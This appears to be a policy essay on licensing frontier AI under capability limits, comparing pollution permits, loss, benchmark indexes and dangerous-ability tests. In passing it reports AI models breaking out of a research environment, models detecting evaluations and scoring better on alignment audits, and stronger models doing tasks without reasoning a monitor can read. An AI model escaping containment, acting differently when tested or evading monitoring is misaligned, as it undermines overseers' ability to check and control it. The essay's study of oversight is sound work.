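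Texas had meanwhile tightened the program. According to EPA's proposal in the Federal Register (2014), the new version removed the 9 percent allowance, strengthened the monitoring rules, and required each permit to identify which units fell under a cap and which had their own limits. The cap also had to fall when a unit shut down for more than six months or became subject to a new regulation. EPA approved the program on condition that Texas make minor changes. Environmental groups challenged the approval in the Fifth Circuit and lost. The judges held in *Environmental Integrity Project v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) that the 2012 decision had already answered the groups' arguments.

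The rulings settled what EPA could demand from Texas, but not whether the caps had hidden excess emissions. Plushnick-Masti reported in 2010, after the program had run for sixteen years, that nobody knew if flexible permits led to more pollution. The 2012 court noted that EPA had made no findings on interference with air quality standards. A government that introduced envelope licenses could avoid this uncertainty by collecting results from the start for every version, including those well below the limit.

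### Where the comparison breaks down

Pollution is a by-product, whereas capability is what an AI developer sells, so a capability limit restricts the product itself. Lasco, which makes bathtubs, reduced its emissions per tub so that it could make more tubs under its cap. Intel could make better chips while using less solvent. Some dangerous knowledge may be separable from the rest, but a model that gets better at programming is likely to get better at hacking as well. A frontier developer will therefore probably reach its limit repeatedly, while Intel never came close. Nuclear safety limits are a better precedent than pollution caps for what happens when a developer reaches its limit.

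Intel also could not release more solvent than it bought, so its purchases set an upper limit on its emissions, and the solvent count erred on the side of caution. A capability test sets no such limit, and a poorly run one is dangerous because it understates what a model can do. A model that solves 34 of Tarn's 100 research tasks may be able to solve 45 with better tools or instructions.

A factory that emits too much one week can emit less the next and still meet its annual cap, but capability does not average out this way. If thieves steal a model during the one week when it is over the limit, it does not help that the developer's other models were well below it.

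The biggest difference from AI is that regulators know which pollutants they are capping. Even so, a cap can let a plant start using something new. A Texas power company, LCRA, asked to burn petroleum coke, a refinery by-product, along with coal at one of its plants. EPA commented that the new fuel should count as a modification. LCRA withdrew the request, on the understanding that once it had a plantwide limit it could burn any fuel that kept emissions under the cap. The Environmental Integrity Project, which cites the case as an example of avoiding review, adds that LCRA apparently never burned the coke. Coke was at least a known fuel, whereas a new AI model may have an ability for which nobody has written a test.

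The FDA's plans avoid that problem by covering only changes that the company can describe in advance. Fibresolve had to diagnose the same disease before and after its update. Tarn could describe its next step as 21 days of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, but it could not list everything the model would then be able to do. Tarn could write the first two parts of an FDA plan reasonably well, but the third, the assessment of benefits and risks, would be mostly guesswork. If the FDA's rule applied to frontier models, nearly every version with an unexpected ability would need a new submission, so advance approval would save little time.

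### What an AI license could borrow

The most useful part of the FDA's system is the comparison of each new version with the previous one. A clause modeled on Fibresolve's would require each version to do at least as well as the last on a fixed set of safety tests, such as whether its written reasoning still reveals misconduct. These tests would catch the kind of decline that Tarn's capability limits miss. The developer or an embedded evaluator could run them without stopping work, and a review would follow only if the results got worse.

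Even under the cap, Intel's permit required the usual review for alterations to the pollution controls and for any change that triggered a legal requirement the permit did not cover. An AI license could likewise require a review when a model shows a dangerous ability outside the tested categories, or when the developer wants to weaken its safeguards, even if every score is within the limits. Someone would still have to notice the new ability, which is a reason to have evaluators explore each model freely as well as run the standard tests.

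The Texas dispute is an argument for separate limits, like Tarn's two. Without them, a license might cap only a model's average score across many tests, and weaker results elsewhere could hide a large gain in hacking, much as a refinery's total emissions could hide those of one unit.

A regulator can also approve part of a change in advance and decide the rest later. Some of the pilot permits approved a category of equipment but left the choice of pollution controls for review when the company was ready to install it. Saturn's car plant in Tennessee had such a permit, and EPA (2014) lists case-by-case decisions on controls for all new units under the plant's cap. The plant could still move a good deal faster, and EPA says it was chosen to make a new General Motors engine partly because it could build production lines quickly. An AI license could approve training in advance but require a short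 security review before staff use a much stronger model.

The pilots also included the "clean building", where every unit's exhaust passes through state-of-the-art controls. A company could add equipment inside without a new decision if the controls met the strictest standard that could apply. The AI equivalent would be a secure computing environment in which a developer could train and test models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment in July 2026, so the regulator would have to test such an environment before relying on it.

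For a permit like Intel's, Oregon's officials wanted a company with a good compliance record, trained staff and proof that it could track its own emissions, because advance approval meant that they would discover violations only after the fact. US nuclear plants may also make some changes without prior approval, but they have to screen and document them. Intel did not have to keep a log of its changes for inspectors, and EPA could estimate their number afterwards only because the company kept its own records. An AI license should require a record of every saved version and its test results, since a regulator can't count on each developer to keep one voluntarily.

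The slowest part of advance approval was writing the permit. Intel's took nearly two years. A developer that produces a new version every 14 days would produce about 50 in that time, and any capability limits in the first draft would be out of date by the end. The government would need a standard license, with test sets and limits that it could change without rewriting the rest. Several of the pilot permits similarly fixed a procedure for testing pollution controls and let the company update the resulting figures without amending the permit. The equivalent in an AI license would be an agreed procedure for replacing test tasks once models can solve most of them.

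## What the capability limit measures

Tarn's license limits how many research tasks a model may solve and how many test networks it may break into. A regulator could instead limit the computing power used in training, the model's pretraining loss, its score on a combined index of benchmarks, or how much it speeds up AI research. These measures differ in how early they are available, what they miss, and whether their values are comparable between companies.

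| Measure | Earliest useful reading | Main blind spot | Does it compare across companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better algorithms and data | Yes, with agreed counting rules |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Everything post-training adds | Only with the same test text and units |
| Combined benchmark index | After some post-training | Abilities outside the benchmarks | Only if one body tests every model in the same way |
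| Tests for specific dangerous abilities | After some post-training, later for trials with people | Dangers nobody has written a test for | Only if one body tests every model in the same way |
| Speed-up of AI research | After staff have used the model | Dangers outside AI research, such as bioweapons | Poorly |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and an operation is much the same at every company.

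Lawmakers have used compute for these reasons. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when answering a question.

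Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, although Caputo had thought it might be "hitting a wall". Compute still became a worse guide to capability, because much of the improvement came from better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations.

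A license that set its limit at 10^26 would therefore have let most of those models through without a review. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. This would bring more models under the law but would not distinguish a strong model from a weak one trained with the same compute. Compute is a poor basis for deciding when a license holder must stop, though it is a reasonable one for deciding who needs a license, as in ControlAI's proposal.

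### Pretraining loss

When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn those probabilities into a loss. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that really did come next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. The full name is cross-entropy loss:

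*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first of them. Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities for two models, treating each word as one token, the sum looks like this:

| Next token | Model A: *p* | Model A: −ln *p* | Model B: *p* | Model B: −ln *p* |
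|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.30 | | 0.94 |

Model B predicts the sentence better, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which gives 3.7 for model A and 2.6 for model B. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining, long before the model can attempt a hacking task. Measuring it requires only text the model has not seen, so nobody has to write tasks or grade answers. Loss also keeps falling after models can correctly answer nearly every question on an ordinary benchmark.

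A lower loss does not always mean better answers, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing the model with the lower perplexity sometimes means choosing the less accurate one. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.7 three times and 0.01 the fourth time. Its best guess is right three times out of four, and its loss is 1.42. Another model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 every time but always gives some wrong token 0.5. Its best guess is never right, yet its loss is 0.92. Real models rarely differ in such a simple way, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss tracks their perceived performance in practice.

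### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use this measure to agree on limits. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a system to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness it. He published OpenAI's own losses as a first step, although this showed competitors where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the data covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and uses unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. They calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

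Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He writes that he does not know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. GPT-4o stood at 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.732 in November. A model with a log-perplexity of *L* gives the right token a probability of *e*^−*L* on average (the geometric mean). This is 40 percent for GPT-4o, 47 percent for Astra, 48 percent for the unreleased model and about 50 percent for the range Pachocki is worried about.

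The 50 percent figure does not show what a model could do to a hospital's computers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a comment by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could still use a loss of 0.70 as a warning that surprises are likely, but could not derive that figure from a particular danger.

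Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in this range, and how to look for holes in their safety cases, before anyone first uses such a model. He expects existing methods for checking alignment to get worse in the same range, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Separately from this range, he proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Developers could pass a limit once they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Other limits would follow the first, each with its own milestone.

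Like Pachocki's proposal, an envelope license has a measured limit and a route past it. But Pachocki's limits would be commitments that companies make without a license, and he does not say who would judge whether a company had reached a milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that gap in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and would want a reasonable third party to judge. They also list four difficulties that Pachocki raised himself: loss is hard to compare between companies, it has no direct link to tests that someone could act on, it ignores progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

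### Companies that count tokens differently

A limit on loss per token treats companies differently because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of the proposal that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Its tokens are therefore smaller and easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than they were.

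The difference can be large. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* split a 2,888-character file with the GPT and Claude tokenizers. Suppose a GPT model and a Claude model predict the whole file equally well, so that each model's token losses add up to 477.

| | GPT-5.x tokenizer | Newest Claude tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 681 | 1,178 |
| Total loss | 477 | 477 |
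| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Loss per character | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With a loss limit of 0.68 per token, Claude would have to stop and GPT could continue, although both predict the file equally well. Measuring loss per character removes the difference.

Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied to the criticism that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal by saying that the adjustment to the rule was not hard. They are right. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares 19 models using a loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. Manheim answered that if OpenAI were trying in good faith to reach a common rule, it would not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needed adjusting. That is a fair complaint about how to negotiate, but it does not count against the measure.

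Companies would also have to use the same test text. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, but only the shapes of the two curves are comparable because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared set of texts fairly easily.

The choice of text used to measure loss seems to matter less than critics feared. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI had measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training, but Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. Differences between tokenizers are an older problem and harder to rule out. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A license would have to specify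 the text, the unit and the method of calculation before it could set a numerical limit.

### A combined benchmark index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), created by the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It relies on item response theory, a method for putting test-takers and test questions on the same scale, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In a common version of the method, a model with ability *C* gets this expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

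expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty scores 73 percent, and one 20 points above scores 88 percent. The statistician finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual scores.

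Two models don't have to take exactly the same tests to be compared on the index, so a regulator could replace benchmarks that have become too easy without starting a new scale. The index also measures the finished model, including what it learned in post-training. It can't be measured as early as loss, because a model fresh from pretraining cannot yet do many of the tasks.

The score is an estimate with a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. If a license set the limit at 155, nobody could say with much confidence whether either model had crossed it.

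The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. An index made up mostly of tasks that developers train for could rise quickly while a model's other abilities hardly changed. It could also miss growth in an ability that the benchmarks don't test.

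Equal steps on the scale are also not necessarily equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the test. A regulator that raised the limit by five points after each review could allow much larger increases in danger at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic also tests Claude with the best settings it has, but tests OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. A license would require one outside body to test every company's models.

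### What loss misses

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published the losses of Anthropic's models in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

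His main objection is that pretraining loss cannot reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show the problem. The losses and the scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI come from Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports them. The two limits are hypothetical and show what each kind of rule would have done.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | With a loss limit of 0.89 | With a score limit of 140 |
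|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Continues | Continues |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Halts | Continues |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Continues | Halts |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Continues | Halts |

GPT-4.5 came from better pretraining, while o1 and o3 improved through reinforcement learning. Since lower loss is better, the license halts any model whose loss falls below the limit. To halt o3, the regulator would have to set the limit above 0.902, which would also halt GPT-4.5, a weaker model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

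Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. An envelope license needs an upper bound to show that a model is not too capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be very capable.

Loss has been a somewhat better guide in 2026 than Kaplan's example suggests. Between Claude Fable 5 and the internal model Anthropic had in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. The steps in between were uneven, though, as Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower.

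Ivanov estimated how much such gains add up to over time. His 19 models were open-weight reasoning models, meaning that anyone can download them and that they work through problems step by step before answering. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and its release date:

score = *k* − *b* × loss + 6.9 × years

The constants *k* and *b* come from the data. Among models with the same loss, newer ones scored 6.9 points higher per year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52 percent of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to tighten the limit by 6.9/*b* every year.

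Ivanov is not sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies, and is even less sure that it would apply under a limit that left post-training as the main way to improve models. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support Pachocki's idea as one part of a larger scheme.

This objection is decisive against a limit based on loss alone. It does not defeat Pachocki's proposal, because he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". However, those limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

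### How a loss limit could change training

The next drawback Kaplan lists is that developers can easily make loss worse. They can change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls near the end of pretraining, add training goals alongside predicting the next token, or use a different kind of training altogether. They can also let the format of their training data drift from that of the test text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model.

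This could happen even if the developer did not cheat. If two methods produced equally good products, a company near its limit would choose the one with the higher loss. Customers pay for the abilities that a benchmark index measures, not for low pretraining loss, so a company that wanted a lower index score would have to sell a worse product or hide what its model could do. Manheim partly disagrees, because he thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its result on a known set of texts.

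The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward riskier methods, such as putting a smaller, cheaper pretrained model through much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, more intensive training makes the resulting misbehavior worse. Flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

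Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. The score measures misaligned behavior, so lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Better pretrained models seemed to learn more from alignment training.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at detecting that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. The comparison is also indirect, because it varies the strength of the pretrained model, whereas the danger Kaplan describes comes from applying more reinforcement learning to a weak one. A direct test would vary the amount of reinforcement learning applied to the same pretrained model.

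Better pretraining can make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that finding but expects monitoring models to improve too. He still thinks it would be riskier to limit pretraining but not reinforcement learning. A license could avoid that choice by limiting what the finished model can do, however the developer trained it.

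### Tests for specific dangerous abilities

Both of Tarn's limits are tests of this kind. They are the easiest to justify to the public because the regulator can explain why it does not want a model to break into well-defended networks, while a score of 155 on an index needs a longer explanation.

Some of these tests are sets of tasks that a computer can run and grade. Others are meant to imitate the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a trial in which people without training attempt a sequence of steps from a simulated biological attack. Only some of them have access to the model, and the difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much the model helps.

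Such a trial is a better measure of real danger than a written exam, but it is slow and imprecise. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 10 percent succeed without the model and 20 percent with it. The model seems to add 10 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 7 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 24 points. The regulator could not tell whether the model was harmless or had more than tripled the success rate. With 500 people in each group, the interval would shrink to between about 6 and 14 points, but no developer could run that trial every two weeks. Automated tests would have to cover most versions, with a human trial when their results came close to the limit.

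Good tests are also scarce. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that policies expect of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes a related argument about company safety policies, which rely partly on tests to show that a model's risk stays below some level. Once a model passes nearly every test, a high score no longer shows how much further its ability goes. The article suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. That would remove the ceiling on scores, but it would be hard to say in advance how many solved problems would indicate that a model is dangerous.

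A test for one danger doesn't measure the others. Tarn's license has no limit on biology, so a version that became good at designing viruses would still be within the license's limits. A general measure, such as loss or an index, might at least show that the model had improved a lot overall.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A license could also limit how much AI speeds up a company's AI research. This limit comes closest to measuring recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki's and Kaplan's employers say they want to keep under control. Kaplan proposes tracking how much AI speeds up research and how much of the work still involves people.

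Those two things are easy to confuse. Suppose that a company does its research tasks one after another and that AI takes over a share *s* of them and does them *k* times as fast. The whole then goes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the work (*s* = 0.26). At that share, the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.74, or about 1.35, even if AI did its share instantly. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was about 2. Both figures can be right, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and because companies do many tasks at the same time. A license that limited AI's share of the work could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

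A measurement also comes too late to decide whether staff may start using a model, because its effect on research shows only after someone has used it. METR's eleven-week assessment would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed a limit of 2, because its range of plausible values was too wide.

Comparisons between companies are even harder, because the speed-up depends on a company's computing power and how it organizes its staff, as well as on the model. The same model could double the pace of research at one company and barely change it at another. The speed-up is also irrelevant to some dangers, since a model can help with a biological attack without being useful to AI researchers. The measure is better suited to a periodic review of the whole company than to a test of each version.

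### One limit or several

Kaplan recommends keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: an index of the finished model's general capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and the speed-up of AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results on models that outsiders cannot use. He and Pachocki therefore agree that one number is not enough, and differ mainly over how much to rely on loss.

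A license with several limits covers more dangers than a license with one. Limits on both loss and the index would have caught o3 as well as GPT-4.5. Having several limits would also give a developer less reason to shift its work into whatever the license does not measure, and a dangerous model would face more tests. If each of three tests had a 20 percent chance of missing the model, and their errors were unrelated, all three would miss it 0.8 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because an evaluator who brings out a model's abilities poorly will get low scores on every test.

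False alarms are the main drawback of using several limits. Suppose measurement error gives each limit a 5 percent chance of wrongly halting a version. With five limits and unrelated errors, the chance of at least one false alarm per version is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent. A developer that makes a new version every 14 days and stops all work for a 90-day review after each false alarm could complete about 20 versions a year with one limit and 11 with five, even if no version actually crossed a limit. Related errors would make the loss smaller, but several noisy limits could still remove much of the speed that an envelope license is meant to provide.

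For each additional limit, the regulator also needs a level it can defend, a test it keeps up to date and a way of comparing companies. The argument over tokenizers was about one of the simplest measures on the list. Companies would have reason to argue over the others too, since a small change in a test could decide which of them has to stop first.

Only some of the measures need to trigger a halt. Tarn's license could use loss only to decide how often to test. Once a model's loss fell below an agreed figure, the embedded evaluator would test it every 3 days instead of every 14, and a false alarm would lead to a few extra tests instead of a 90-day stop. An unusually large rise in the general index could also lead to more frequent testing, as well as a search for abilities outside the standard tests. The regulator could review the speed-up of research every few months. Only the research tasks,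 the test networks and perhaps a biology test would trigger a halt, so the regulator would need to set only two or three limits precisely.

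## Where the limit is set

A capability limit lasts until a developer's models reach it. How long that takes depends on how far away the limit is and how fast the models improve:

lifetime = distance to the limit / rate of progress

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and by about 0.156 per year after it. If a regulator set a limit 0.02 below the loss of a developer's best model, the developer would reach it in about 47 weeks at the old rate and in slightly less than 7 weeks at the new rate.

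A wider band lasts longer. The last column of this table assumes that each crossing stops all work for a 90-day review.

| Width of the band | Lifetime at the old rate | Lifetime at the new rate | Share of time spent working at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 47 weeks | 7 weeks | 34% |
| 0.05 | 119 weeks | 17 weeks | 57% |
| 0.14 | 332 weeks | 47 weeks | 78% |

To make a limit last 47 weeks at the new rate, the regulator would need a band about 0.14 wide. That is the distance between GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator that approved a band of that width in 2024 would have approved Astra without knowing what it could do.

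The same arithmetic applies to the range of losses that worries Pachocki. OpenAI's unreleased model was 0.032 away from that range in November, a distance OpenAI would cover in about 17 months at the old rate and 11 weeks at the new one. It could take even less time if AI improves the training methods. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

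### How far to trust the rate

The steep part of METR's fit depends on the few models OpenAI has released since February. METR left out the unreleased model. OpenAI also admits it measured loss on a small amount of text, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

The improvement was also less even than a straight line would show. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a much older model, so most of the fall to Astra's 0.761 happened after GPT-5.5. That fall was more than 0.1, or over five bands of 0.02. One new pretraining run could therefore take a developer all the way through a narrow band, even if the band would last for weeks at the average rate.

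The fast rate may not continue. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and it should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The commenter treats this as the default explanation but does not insist that it is true.

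Other measures accelerated much less. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own capability index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two broader capability indexes did not, and METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note.

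Progress also speeds up at different times at different companies. A commenter in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The commenter suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. A regulator that used one rate for the whole industry would have misjudged at least one of the two companies for most of 2025.

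A regulator could not have settled these questions by November, and did not need to. If it wrongly assumes the fast rate, limits last longer than planned, but if it wrongly assumes the slow rate, models can improve dangerously between tests.

### Working out the safety margin

The limit has to be far enough below the dangerous level that a model which passes its test is still safe when the next test comes. The safety margin therefore has three parts:

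margin = growth between tests + allowance for measurement error + later gains from post-training and tools

In the invented example of Tarn, the limit is 40 research tasks and the danger level about 60, which leaves a margin of 20.

Tarn's versions went from 22 tasks to 47 in 42 days, or about 0.6 tasks a day. The evaluator tests every 14 days, so at that rate Tarn would gain about 8 tasks between tests.

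**Measurement error.** If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks, the score of a model that solves 40 of them has a standard error of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 4.9 tasks. To be 95 percent sure that the model's ability is within the limit, the regulator adds 1.645 × 4.9, or about 8 tasks, to its score.

**Later gains.** A model that solves 34 tasks in the test might solve 45 with better tools or instructions, so the regulator adds 11.

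The total is about 27 tasks. Tarn's margin of 20 is too small, and its limit should be 32 instead of 40. The regulator can win back some of that room with better measurement:

| | Test every 14 days, 100 tasks | Test every 3 days, 100 tasks | Test every 3 days, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 8.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Measurement error | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Later gains | 11 | 11 | 11 |
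| Margin | 27.4 | 20.9 | 16.8 |
| Highest safe limit, per 100 tasks | 32 | 39 | 43 |

The calculation uses Tarn's average growth, but a cautious regulator would plan for the fastest growth it had seen. Tarn's model grew at twice the average rate when it went from 38 tasks to 47 in a week. At that speed it could gain 18 tasks between tests, and the highest safe limit in the first column would drop to 22 or 23.

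Later gains are the hardest part to estimate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user compared pairs of Anthropic models that probably came from the same pretraining run. The models in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index, or about three weeks of progress at the current trend of 29 points a year. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much larger, at 22 points, which would be about nine months of progress at the same trend. Lorica attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

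The margin is for improvements that nobody would test, such as a new tool that staff connect to an approved model, or extra training by someone who has stolen the model. It does not have to cover all of those nine months, because the license requires a test of each new version, and a model like o3 would be tested separately.

Measurement error can also be larger than the formula suggests, because the formula covers only chance. METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, a limit based on them could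 therefore halt a developer almost five months too early or too late.

In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A regulator may therefore know quite accurately how fast AI is improving and still be unsure how far it is from the limit.

### The cost of a tight limit

If the regulator corrects Tarn's limit to 32, version 2 exceeds it with 34 tasks, so versions 2 and 3 both need a review and advance approval saves only one of three reviews. If tests run every 3 days and use 400 tasks, the limit can be 43, and only version 3 needs a review. Better testing makes an envelope license faster than case-by-case review without making it less safe.

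A loose limit may never halt anyone. A limit on loss could have this problem because nobody knows how low loss can go. If a regulator set the limit at 0.50 and the lowest achievable loss was 0.55, a developer could comply with the license forever, however dangerous its models became. Intel's pollution cap never halted anything either, but Oregon knew the solvent's effects at that level.

Raising the limit also gets harder as models approach the dangerous level. Tarn's regulator can't grant a limit of 50 unless it cuts the margin to 10 tasks or decides that new safeguards have made a model at 60 tasks safe. The regulator can raise the limit at early reviews without changing anything else, but at later ones it needs to see real progress on safety first.

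### Why limits may be too loose

A developer knows more than the regulator about its upcoming models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tracked its loss privately since at least 2019 and published the figures only in November 2026. OpenAI's unreleased model was 0.029 ahead of Astra, or about ten weeks of progress at the new rate. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's December charts also included unreleased internal models from August, September and November. A company that knows its next model's score can ask for a limit just above it and call that limit cautious.

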